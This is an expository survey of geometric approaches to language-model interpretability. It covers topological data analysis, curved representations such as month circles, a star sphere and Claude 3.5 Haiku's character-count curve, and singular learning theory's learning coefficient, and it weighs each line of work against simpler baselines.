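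In five of six models, the topological direction raised this score by between 0.001 and 0.018 over the plain average, which already scored about 1.95 to 1.98. The score can't exceed 2 when the two groups are equal in size, so there was almost no room to improve. Guérand and Nguyen also tried 13 layers in each model and reported the one where their method had the largest advantage on those same prompts, which favours their method. In the sixth model, Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 0.50 to 1.25, but mostly because the plain average did unusually badly there. Guérand and Nguyen say they don't expect the current version of their method to beat the best existing ones.

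| Study | Each point is | Amount of data | Rival or null model | Result of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | One written reasoning step | Three sets of test problems, with a few steps per answer | Token count and time | The rivals predicted accuracy better |
| Malhotra and colleagues | The last token of one prompt | 250 prompts per cloud, four models | Variance, mean distance, shuffled order, random cloud | Same early burst, but longer-lasting changes |
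| Jiang and colleagues | One token of a question | 11,842 and 3,200 questions, eight models | Seven neurons, prompting | Better on average, with length untested |
| Guérand and Nguyen | The last token of one prompt | 416 harmful and at least 512 harmless prompts, six models | Difference of averages | Almost no gain in five models |

### Does the method pass the six signs?

Topological data analysis passes nearly all of these tests for grid cells. Theorists had predicted a particular shape, the barcodes could have shown a different one, and the predicted shape did not appear in the shuffled data. The neuroscientists also started with a problem, how grid cells are connected, and turned to topology once they had data from enough cells to use it.

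The theorems behind persistent homology also hold for language models, but using it to find a shape requires enough points to cover the shape and meaningful distances between them. A few hundred points in a space with thousands of dimensions may provide neither. None of the four studies set out to confirm a predicted shape, such as a torus, in the model's activations. The biggest problem is how well simpler alternatives do. Variance accounts for most of neural persistence in deep layers, token counts predict correct reasoning better than loops do, and steering with a difference of averages works almost as well as steering with clusters. It is hard to judge so soon whether these methods will stay in use, but most interpretability researchers don't use barcodes day to day.

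Gunnar Carlsson, a mathematician who helped found topological data analysis, is more optimistic. In an online discussion, he argues that building "understood" features into networks will help people guide and control them, and he expects this to be very important for language models too. His own research suggests how this could work. In 2008 his group found that small patches of photographs, such as edges at different angles, lie close to a surface called a Klein bottle, which contains a circle of edges ordered by angle. About ten years later, he and Rickard Brüel Gabrielsson found the same circle in the filters that image-recognition networks had learned. Carlsson and other colleagues then built networks with filters taken from these shapes, and reported that these networks learned faster and from less data than ordinary ones.

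This is a better argument than any of the language-model results, because researchers first found the shape in the data and it then proved useful in design. A sceptic could reply that topology wasn't needed to find the circle, since edges can point in any direction and directions obviously form a circle. Text also has fewer shapes that anyone knows in advance.

The months of the year are an exception, and researchers using other methods have already found circles for them in language models. These circles would make a good first test of whether persistent homology can find a known shape in real activations without also finding it in a random copy of the network. But researchers don't need a barcode to find a circle they can see on an ordinary two-dimensional plot. The method would be more useful for a shape that nobody can see in such a plot, like the torus in the rats' brain activity.

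## What has the geometry of representations explained?

Language models represent weekdays and months as circles, which attracted attention because they seemed to contradict the linear representation hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a model stores each concept as a direction in activation space, and a circle doesn't fit along a single direction. Researchers have since reported curves, surfaces and a sphere, and in at least one case they also worked out how a model uses the shape.

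### Concepts as directions

Take a concept that is either present or absent, such as whether a text is in French. The hypothesis claims that there is a direction d such that, for an activation h and any positive α,

P(French | h + αd) > P(French | h).

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates this definition from Park and colleagues, who also required that shifting the activation along d not change unrelated concepts.

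People who accept the linear representation hypothesis can mean different things by it. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that activations are sums of feature directions from the claim that a linear readout can recover each feature. Even if both are true, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. This difference matters because an engineer could stretch a model's final activations in one direction and shrink the matching weights to compensate. The outputs would stay the same, but a circle would become an ellipse, and perpendicular directions might no longer be perpendicular.

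Plain directions still explain a lot. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, built 32 directions such as soft–hard, each from ten pairs of opposites, and measured where 360 words fell along them. In two Llama models, these positions correlated with people's ratings of the same words on every scale, at about 0.3 to over 0.8. Pushing a word towards "beautiful" also changed the model's ratings of it on other scales, especially those whose directions were closer in angle to beautiful–ugly. Someone who steers a model can therefore estimate some of the side effects in advance.

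### A circle and a sphere

A straight line represents the days of the week poorly because it puts Sunday and Monday at opposite ends. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need two or more dimensions and don't split into simpler ones. On a circle of radius 1, a horizontal coordinate of 0.5 leaves only two possible vertical coordinates, about 0.87 and −0.87, so the two coordinates aren't independent features. They found circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. After intervening on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they concluded that the models use them to add days and months.

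The mathematicians Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, reported finding a sphere in how language models represent the night sky. They gave seven open models prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects in the night sky. They reduced the activations to the eight directions in which they varied most, then left out one object at a time and used the others to predict its position in the sky. At the best layers of six of the models, the predictions accounted for 65% to 85% of the variation, with a typical error of 12° to 21°, compared with 90° for random guesses.

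They also tested two rival shapes, a flat star chart and a three-dimensional map. A flat chart has a seam, so neighbouring stars on either side of it end up at opposite edges. The distances between activations showed no sign of a seam. A three-dimensional map would place distant stars further out, but the activations showed no consistent pattern of this kind.

It isn't clear what the sphere is for. Berdnikov and Liokumovich kept the prompt wordings that gave the best results, and with general prompts, such as "X was named after", the signal in the top eight directions was close to zero. The models that can reason before answering gave most stars' coordinates to within 1° when asked directly, so they must have a more accurate source than the sphere. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, gave accurate coordinates despite having hardly any sphere.

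### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

The most complete account of a model using a curve is Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). It examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width, such as old emails and court rulings. A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a list of tokens, with no information about their lengths.

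In Gurnee and colleagues' main example, the lines hold about 50 characters and the current one has reached 42. The word "tin" would bring it to 46, including the space, so it fits. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should break the line. To decide, the model has to count the characters so far, infer the width from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet. When the researchers inserted line breaks into ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, the model was predicting the breaks correctly with high probability by the third line at every width.

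They averaged the activations in an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among these averages, which lay along a twisting curve in those dimensions, a bit like a spring. A linear probe had already predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. A researcher who used only the probe would have concluded that the model stores the count along a single direction.

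A curve has practical advantages for the model. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinct, and the model's rescaling steps would squeeze it. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. A curve that bends through six dimensions is a compromise between the two. Gurnee and colleagues simulated 100 points in six dimensions, each attracted to its neighbours along a loop and repelled by all the others, and the points settled into a similar rippled curve.

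The curve also makes subtraction easy. The width of the previous line lies on a curve of its own, stored at the line-break token. An attention head uses one matrix to turn the count into its query and another to turn the width into the line break's key. In a simplified version with two dimensions, a count of i sits on a circle at an angle of 2i degrees, and a width of k sits at 2k degrees. If the head turns the counts forward by 22°, the dot product of query and key, which sets the attention, is

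cos(2°(k − i − 11)),

which peaks when 11 characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers lay on straight lines, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing as the line filled up, with no peak near the end.

The cosine is the same with 5 characters left as with 17, so one head isn't enough to distinguish them. Gurnee and colleagues found this ambiguity in a real head. They then predicted that there would be other such heads and found them, each with its peak at a different distance from the end of the line. Before the heads act, the vectors for count and width have cosines of at most about 0.25 with one another. A boundary head's matrices align them almost exactly, offset by a few characters. A random head in the same layer produced almost no pattern.

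Late in the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. When Gurnee and colleagues used this boundary to rank a place where the line should break against one where it shouldn't, the ranking was correct 91% of the time.

The researchers intervened to check that the model uses the count. Deleting the dimensions that hold the count had a large effect on the loss only where the next token was a line break. For comparison, they also deleted the same number of random dimensions. In the aluminum example, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. Changing only the six dimensions, at two tokens in three early layers, changed whether the model broke the line.

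They also used their account to design an illusion. Some of the counting heads also attend to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt, without changing the length of the line, diverted these heads' attention and disrupted the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the top prediction. The few strings that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code or separators, and strings that diverted more of the heads' attention tended to disrupt it more.

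Exchanging averages would work whether the counts lay on a curve or a line, so the swapping experiment doesn't test the shape. The evidence for the curve comes mainly from how the attention heads' matrices rotate it. Outsiders can't inspect Claude 3.5 Haiku, although the researchers released material on the same task in two open models. The researchers also didn't work out how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines, or how it handles next words that take more than one token.

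Gurnee and colleagues turned to geometry quite late in their project. They first tried probes but made little progress because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They learned where to look from the features of a relative of the sparse autoencoder, ten of which cover the whole counting curve. They regard the list of features and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing, but the list is much more complicated.

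### Why the months form a circle

A model's representations may also form a shape for reasons unrelated to how the model calculates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle formed by representations of the months to how often words appear near one another.

Their proofs concern word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector. If words i and j appear near each other with probability Pᵢⱼ, and have overall probabilities Pᵢ and Pⱼ, these models learn from a table with entries of roughly

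Mᵢⱼ = log(Pᵢⱼ / PᵢPⱼ).

An entry is zero when two words appear together as often as they would by chance. Earlier work had shown that the words' coordinates come from the table's main eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that, when multiplied by the table, is only scaled by a constant, called its eigenvalue. Each coordinate is scaled by the square root of the corresponding eigenvalue.

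Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are. Say it is 0.3 for a month with itself, 0.2 for neighbours, then 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2, and −0.3 for months half a year apart. Each row of the table is then the row above shifted by one place, which makes it a circulant matrix. Number the months from 0 to 11 and try the list cos(30°j). In row i, the months d places ahead and d places behind have the same entry, and

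cos(30°(i + d)) + cos(30°(i − d)) = 2 cos(30°d) cos(30°i).

Every such pair therefore contributes a multiple of cos(30°i), so the whole row does too, and the cosine is an eigenvector. The sine is an eigenvector for the same reason, with the same eigenvalue, here about 1.49. A constant list is also an eigenvector, but it gives every month the same coordinate, so it doesn't affect the shape. The remaining eigenvectors are waves that complete more than one cycle a year, and their largest eigenvalue is 0.20. Month j's two main coordinates are thus proportional to cos(30°j) and sin(30°j), which puts the 12 months at equal intervals around a circle. In this example the circle accounts for 83% of the variation, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

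Karkada and colleagues compared the theory with embeddings they trained on English Wikipedia and with activations from the language model Gemma 2 2B. The months formed the predicted circle in both. To find the circle in the embeddings, they had to leave out "May" because it is also a verb, but Gemma could distinguish the two meanings from context. Years don't wrap around, so the theory predicts an open curve for them. Plotting any two of the curve's coordinates should give a Lissajous figure, the looping pattern that two combined sine waves trace. The embeddings followed these figures, with kinks at the years of the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss the wars.

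The theory also predicts that when a linear probe reads a year from a limited number of coordinates, its squared error halves each time that number doubles. The embeddings roughly matched this prediction. The evidence from a map of 48 US states is weaker, because Karkada and colleagues chose the settings by eye and the agreement is only qualitative.

Their most surprising experiment removed the information about which months appear together. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Adding just ten strongly seasonal words to the 12 months was enough to recover the circle, but adding the numbers from one to seventeen did not help. The theory also explains this result, because the seasonal eigenvalues grow with the number of seasonal words, so altering the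 144 entries for pairs of months hardly affects them.

The theory's simplest proofs assume the table has no negative eigenvalues, but the real table has about as many negative as positive. Karkada and colleagues give a weaker assumption that still produces the circle. They usually predict the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves correctly, but get the absolute sizes wrong. The proofs don't cover transformers. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) had explained straight directions similarly, by proving that in a simplified model of text they arise from learning which words follow which contexts.

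### Does the model use the shape?

The months are arranged in a circle even in word embeddings, which do no arithmetic. Finding the same circle in a language model is therefore weak evidence that the model adds months by rotating around that circle.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, examined how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model represents the months as a circle, but it does the addition in ordinary base ten rather than around the circle. It adds six and eight to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same machinery for addition in other tasks, and the features involved repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, not every 12. This conflicts with Engels and colleagues' explanation of a closely related model, but perhaps not with their observations, because if the model reads "August" from the circle,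 changing the circle will change the answer however the model does the sum.

It is also uncertain whether the space between the points means anything. Engels and colleagues reported that the circles reflect a continuous notion of time, which suggests that a point between Monday and Tuesday stands for a time between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) questions this for days of the week, using 49,678 web excerpts that each end in the name of a day. The researchers tried all seven days at the end of each excerpt, keeping the rest of the text the same. If the preceding text shifts all seven points by the same amount, it may place an activation between two days without moving it round the ring.

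*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) compared changing a model's predictions by moving its activations along a curve with the usual method of moving them in a straight line. The researchers gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model learned to predict numbers with about the right average and spread, and its activations for different averages lay along a curve. The researchers then tried to raise the predicted average from 300 to 500. Pushing the activation in a straight line towards the point for 700 produced an average of 500, but with far too wide a spread. Following the curve preserved the spread much better. The task was artificial, but the result shows that using the geometry can make a practical difference.

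### Comparing one shape with another

Most reports of a shape start with someone noticing it in a plot, which makes it easy to overlook other shapes that fit equally well. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, turned the choice into a contest. For each candidate shape, they write down how far apart any two items should be. If two dates are a fraction δ of a year apart, a circle of radius 1 puts them at a distance of

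2 sin(π min(δ, 1 − δ)),

so 31 December and 1 January almost touch, while on a line they are a whole year apart. A program finds the linear projection of the activations that best reproduces these distances, and the researchers score it on examples it hasn't seen.

Calendar dates fitted a circle best in most of the models, and durations fitted a line with a logarithmic scale. The shape also changed with the question. When the prompt asked who was born in spring, the same dates formed clusters. But the main question about dates was who did something first in the year, which requires an order from January to December, and a circle doesn't help with that. The circle may come from the statistics of the training text.

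Tiblias and colleagues ran more checks than most. Shuffling the labels lowered the score for one task in Llama-3.2-3B from 2.17 to 0.47. Adding noise to as few as two of the dimensions they had found reduced the model's accuracy, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. But the scores of rival shapes were often close. For the positions of world cities, a sphere scored 2.29 in the same model and the next best shape scored 2.12. The researchers separated some of the close scores by resampling their data 500 times, which can make a small difference statistically significant without making it larger. They also suggest that a model may hold several shapes at once. Their result for cities came before the star study, which was presented as the first example of a curved feature of this kind.

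Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, doesn't specify the shape in advance. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict a year z from an activation x. Modell's probe also chooses which function of the year to predict, by minimising the average of

(f(z) − w·x − b)²

over both the weights w and b and the function f. It requires f to vary, since predicting a constant would be trivial, and penalises functions that wiggle too much. Further functions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, give the curve's other coordinates. Modell trained the probe on half of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020, and tested it on the other half. In a middle layer of Llama 2-7b, it found functions that roughly pick out decades, with test R² values between 0.34 and 0.44.

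Pushing activations along the resulting curve could change the release year the model gave for a work. This worked best around layers 8 and 14 and had no effect after about layer 20. Modell compared the results with the model's normal answers but not with pushing along a straight line, so it's hard to say how much the curve contributed. The method also needs a lot of data, perhaps tens of thousands of labelled examples for the largest models.

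### Manifolds as vocabulary

Researchers can also use the language of manifolds without learning much about a model. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) treats all of a model's activations as one smooth manifold, with distances based on how much the predicted next token changes. According to its main tested theorem, the share of positions where the top two tokens' scores differ by less than ε should be proportional to ε when ε is small. Mabrok found almost exactly this in six models.

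The same would be true of nearly any quantity that varies smoothly and can come close to zero. If 2% of sprint finals are won by less than 0.01 seconds, then about 4% are probably won by less than 0.02, and explaining this doesn't require a manifold. An untrained network would very likely pass the test too. Mabrok also found that the activations vary locally in only about 20 dimensions, and that this number peaks in the middle layers. Extending this to six models is useful, but other researchers had reported a similar rise and fall in 2019 and 2023.

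### How the approach scores

Judged by the six signs, the counting study does about as well as anything in interpretability. The character count is a real quantity that the researchers could set exactly, as Sáez's group could set the signals to their stem cells. The predictions about further heads and "@@" could have failed, and the researchers used random heads and random dimensions as null models. Describing the curve was also simpler than listing features, the main alternative.

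The symmetry theory also passes most of the tests, but as an explanation of where shapes come from. It predicted curves and error rates that Karkada and colleagues could measure, and the numbers from one to seventeen were a good control. The star sphere is at an earlier stage. It beat two rival shapes, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich didn't report running the same prompts on an untrained copy of a model, which would be an easy null test, or intervening to see whether the sphere affects the answers. Mabrok's theorem fails on the second sign, because it's hard to think of a model that would have contradicted it.

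It is too early to judge whether geometry will have lasting use in interpretability, although it is a good sign that researchers had the problem before they turned to geometry. The approach is most likely to be limited by whether researchers can estimate the shapes they care about. Nearly every success so far has depended on known coordinates, such as those for character counts, dates and stars. Nobody has comparable coordinates for deception, so safety researchers looking for it will probably have to keep relying on directions.

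## What has the geometry of the loss landscape explained?

A curve in a model's activations can show how the model represents something, but not why training produced that representation. Some researchers look for the reason in the shape of the loss landscape. Interpretability researchers have taken up one such approach, singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe began developing around 2000 and set out in a 2009 book. Its theorems concern an idealised kind of learning, and how much they apply to real networks is still uncertain.

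### Counting the weights that matter

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's outputs unchanged. The lowest points of the loss landscape therefore form connected valleys, some of which cross.

Classical statistics assumes that the loss is lowest at a single setting of the weights and rises around it like a bowl. The usual penalty for complexity is then (d/2) log n, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of data points. This penalty is far too high if many of the weights make no difference. Statisticians call models that break the assumption "singular".

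Watanabe replaced d/2 with the learning coefficient, λ. Take all the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value, and call their volume V(ε). As ε shrinks,

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor. If there is one weight and the loss is w², the acceptable weights lie between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/4.

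| Loss near the minimum | λ | Volume when ε becomes 10,000 times smaller | λ log n for a million samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 10,000 times smaller | 13.8 |
| w² | 1/2 | 100 times smaller | 6.9 |
| (u + v)² | 1/2 | 100 times smaller | 6.9 |
| w⁴ | 1/4 | 10 times smaller | 3.5 |
| flat | 0 | unchanged | 0 |

In the third row, u and v can change in opposite directions without affecting the loss, so the two weights count as one. The steepness of the bowl doesn't affect the coefficient, which is the same for 100w² as for w².

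The last column is the penalty in Watanabe's free energy formula,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the average loss at the minimum. The formula describes a Bayesian learner, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates all the probabilities as data arrive. Nearly all the probability ends up in the region with the lowest F.

Suppose region A has a coefficient of 10, and region B has a coefficient of 30 but a loss lower by 0.01. With n samples, B has an advantage of 0.01n from its accuracy and a penalty of 20 log n from its complexity. At 10,000 samples the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 184, so A is favored, but at 50,000 samples the advantage is 500 and the penalty is 216, so B is favored. The learner should therefore keep the simpler solution until about 20,000 samples and then switch quite suddenly.

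The proofs assume a very large number of data points, n, and a loss that is analytic, a strong form of smoothness that ReLU networks lack. Real training also follows a single path downhill, whereas Bayesian learning tracks the probability of every setting of the weights. Researchers have seen similar sudden transitions in both kinds of learning in small autoencoders, but that is limited evidence about language models. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob warns that with many weights and a finite amount of data, the formula's error could be exponentially large.

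### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate λ exactly for an ordinary trained network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it by taking a random walk from the trained weights. Each step combines a push downhill, some noise and a pull back towards the start. The estimate is

nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where a larger nβ makes the walk prefer low losses more strongly. This works exactly in the simplest cases. If the walk visits each w with probability proportional to exp(−nβw²), the average of nβw² is 1/2. With w⁴ in place of w², it is 1/4.

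The method was validated on deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several matrices with no ReLU in between, because mathematicians have a formula for the coefficient of these networks. The estimates agreed with the formula in networks of up to 100 million weights. But Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the formula gives only a lower bound for the randomly generated weights in that test. They made linear networks whose exact coefficients they knew and compared five versions of the walk. The standard version was accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate minima. A version that adapts the step size to each weight was more reliable.

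Hitchcock and Hoogland also acknowledge that no theorem guarantees these walks explore the landscape properly. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) found that, on a small ReLU network, the standard walk's estimates agreed with those of a slower, more established method. This is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than agreement with a known answer.

In other networks, researchers can only compare estimates with one another. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18, an image classifier, and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images. Training loss was near zero in most of these runs, so comparing losses could not have revealed the difference.

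The definition of λ closely resembles that of the correlation dimension from chaos theory. Both are exponents that describe how a count or volume shrinks with scale, and both calculations give a number even when the data do not follow a power law.

### Stages of training

Developmental interpretability is the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Timaeus, a research organisation founded in 2023, has done much of this research. In its first progress report, Timaeus listed two main uncertainties: whether anyone could estimate the theory's quantities in large enough models, and whether the theory's predictions held in real networks.

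The best-known study is by Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights, and divided training into five stages by marking a boundary wherever the estimate levelled off. In the first stage, which lasted 900 steps, the model learned which token tends to follow which. In the second, which ended at step 6,500, it learned common longer sequences. In the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, which copies earlier patterns in a text. For example, after seeing "Dursley" once, a model with this circuit can complete "Durs" with "ley". They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

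A second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its prompt. It also went through five stages, and the researchers could interpret four of them.

The researchers found the stage boundaries first and then searched for changes in the model that coincided with them. They did not predict what would happen in any stage. Someone who tracks enough quantities can probably find a change near almost any boundary, so it would help to know how often changes also coincide with randomly placed boundaries. In the study's favour, similar stages appeared in five training runs with different random starts.

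The estimated coefficient also fell during some stages, including the first part of the induction circuit's formation. In the standard picture, the learner moves to more complex solutions as it gets more data, so the coefficient should rise. Hoogland and colleagues say that fully explaining the falls is an open problem.

George Wang and colleagues refined the method in 2025 by letting only one attention head's weights vary at a time. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports that this version separates heads with different roles in models whose mechanisms were already known. That is a better test than the five stages because researchers knew the right answer before they estimated the coefficients.

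### Changing the data

Newer work measures susceptibilities, which describe how strongly each part of a network responds to a small change in the mix of training data. In *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), Andrew Gordon and colleagues used them to sort tokens in context into 510 interpretable clusters for Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. The clusters stayed coherent when the team used susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion weights. About half the clusters matched features from sparse autoencoders, but this is only modest support because autoencoders also find interpretable features in random networks.

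In *Patterning* (2026), George Wang and Daniel Murfet used susceptibilities in reverse, to work out which training data to emphasise to produce a chosen change inside a model. In a small language model, they made the induction circuit form earlier or later. In a model that checks whether parentheses balance, they used the learning coefficients of two possible algorithms to steer training towards one or the other. These experiments could easily have failed, which makes them the strongest evidence for the approach so far. They also suggest that developers might be able to prevent an unwanted mechanism from forming instead of having to find and remove it later.

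*Patterning* assumes that gradient descent finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses susceptibilities to reduce biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Ji and colleagues report that the reward model has 9 billion weights.

The learning coefficient, λ, may also predict how far engineers can compress a model. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals et al., 2025) proves that a neural network can be used to encode data with a code whose extra length depends on λ. This connects λ to compressibility, which engineers can measure, and researchers have applied related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights.

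### A test on a billion weights

By the end of 2024, Murfet and colleagues at Timaeus considered their main concerns about scaling settled. Ji and colleagues at UCLA give reasons to doubt this. They studied how Pythia-1B matches closing brackets to opening ones. They first identified the circuit for this task using interventions alone, and found that it consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and MLPs. They then measured the loss landscape around each component at 154 points in training.

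In tests, the standard random walk moved weights by several times their typical size. This changed the model's predictions, so the walk no longer described the loss landscape near the trained model. Pulling the walk back toward the trained weights strongly enough to preserve the predictions produced an estimate that reflected little besides the pull.

Ji and colleagues therefore considered only changes that nearly preserved the predictions. Within that region, ordinary curvature accounted for almost the whole estimate. A direction with curvature μ contributes

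½ × sμ / (1 + sμ),

where a larger s makes the estimate sensitive to gentler slopes. If sμ is 100, the contribution is about 0.495, and if it is 0.01, the contribution is about 0.005. The estimate is therefore roughly half the number of steep directions. In a typical case at one moderately large setting of s, terms like w⁴ changed it by only about 0.03%.

This number should level off as s increases if the data determine some directions and leave the others free. In Pythia-1B it kept growing because the curvatures ranged from large to tiny without a gap. The coefficient may still exist in the limit of infinite data, but no single number described the model at the scales Ji and colleagues could examine. Chaos researchers had the same problem when the slope of their graphs did not level off.

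Hoogland and colleagues reported that curvature was a poor substitute for the coefficient, because it revealed only one of the four boundaries between stages in their smaller transformer. But they used the total curvature and the largest curvatures, which mostly reflect the few directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Ji and colleagues used the full range of curvatures, which is a stronger alternative to the coefficient.

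The link between geometry and what components do was also weaker than it first appeared. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in the effect of removing it, with a median correlation of 0.51. The correlation was still 0.50 when Ji and colleagues replaced each component's own effect with the median effect across the model, so most of the link was a trend shared by the whole model. At the end of training, the ranking of components by estimated learning coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with their ranking by the effect of removal on artificial strings of brackets, but only 0.16 on natural text.

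Unlike the more careful measurements, the estimates from the standard walk rose and fell with how well the model represented the distance to the last unmatched bracket. The walk may therefore be useful for detecting learning even where it doesn't measure λ.

### Does the theory explain generalisation?

Some introductions to singular learning theory presented it as an explanation of why neural networks usually do well on new examples, even though they often have enough weights to memorise their training data. According to these introductions, learning favours regions with a low learning coefficient, which correspond to simple functions, and simple functions generalise.

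In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), Joar Skalse objected that a function with a low learning coefficient isn't necessarily simple. Skalse's example was a polynomial whose x⁴ term is multiplied by one weight, its x³ term by the product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is the product of five. Skalse argued that the theory would favour x⁴ over the constant 1 as an explanation of a single data point. The details don't quite work, because with one data point every solution has the same learning coefficient, 1/2.

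A smaller example makes Skalse's point correctly. Let

f(x) = a² + bx⁴.

If the true function is the constant 1, then a is 1 and b is 0. The loss rises quadratically in both directions, so λ is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. If the true function is x⁴, then a is 0 and b is 1. Near a = 0, a small change in a affects the function only through a², so the loss rises as a⁴ and λ is 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. Under the theory, x⁴ therefore counts as simpler than a constant only because of how we wrote the model.

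Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that the theory does have implications for generalisation. Watanabe proved that a Bayesian learner's expected excess loss on new data approaches λ/n, where λ is the learning coefficient and n is the number of samples. If λ is 100 and n is 10,000, for example, the excess loss would be about 0.01. But this doesn't explain why λ should be low for neural networks trained on photographs or text.

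Murfet replied that the theory came close to explaining how a model with too many weights can generalise at all, but agreed that it did not explain why neural networks in particular do so on natural data, and that some introductions had misled readers. Murfet saw the theory's value in understanding sudden changes and emerging structure. Skalse accepted that it might help there, and also thought that low coefficients probably do go with simple functions in real networks. The remaining disagreement was mostly about how to investigate that link. Skalse would study directly which functions most weight settings produce, while other commenters expected to get the same information from the geometry of the loss.

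### The relation to catastrophe theory

Singular learning theory and catastrophe theory both use the mathematics of degenerate points, and Hoogland and colleagues cite Thom and Waddington as inspirations. Thom's theorem assumes that a system has a potential, which nobody could identify when catastrophe theory was applied to a prison. That assumption holds much better for neural networks, because their developers choose the loss and can compute it for any weights.

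Thom's list of seven shapes still doesn't apply to networks, because their symmetries make the loss degenerate along entire valleys. Watanabe instead used Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolving singularities, which covers any analytic function. The weak point is now what Watanabe's theory assumes about learning, because gradient descent isn't Bayesian and most of the weights it passes through aren't minima.

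Loose language could cause trouble, as it did for catastrophe theory. A commenter on Timaeus's founding announcement asked researchers who write about a "phase transition" to say whether they mean anything more than an S-shaped loss curve.

The experiments that steer training do best on the six signs because they tested risky predictions that came true. The work on stages of training is less convincing because the stages were interpreted only after they were found. In Pythia-1B, the coefficient is hard to estimate, curvature accounts for nearly all of it, and most of the apparent link with components' roles also appears when the roles are replaced by a model-wide average. Most of the research still comes from one group of collaborators, although the UCLA study and *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026), an economics paper that cites the group's work, show some outside interest.

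The theory has a longer record in statistics, where researchers use Watanabe's methods to compare Bayesian models. Lau and colleagues cite a 2020 study of how unevenly COVID-19 spread from person to person. That study used Bayesian inference on a small model, so it didn't rely on the assumption that gradient descent behaves like a Bayesian learner.
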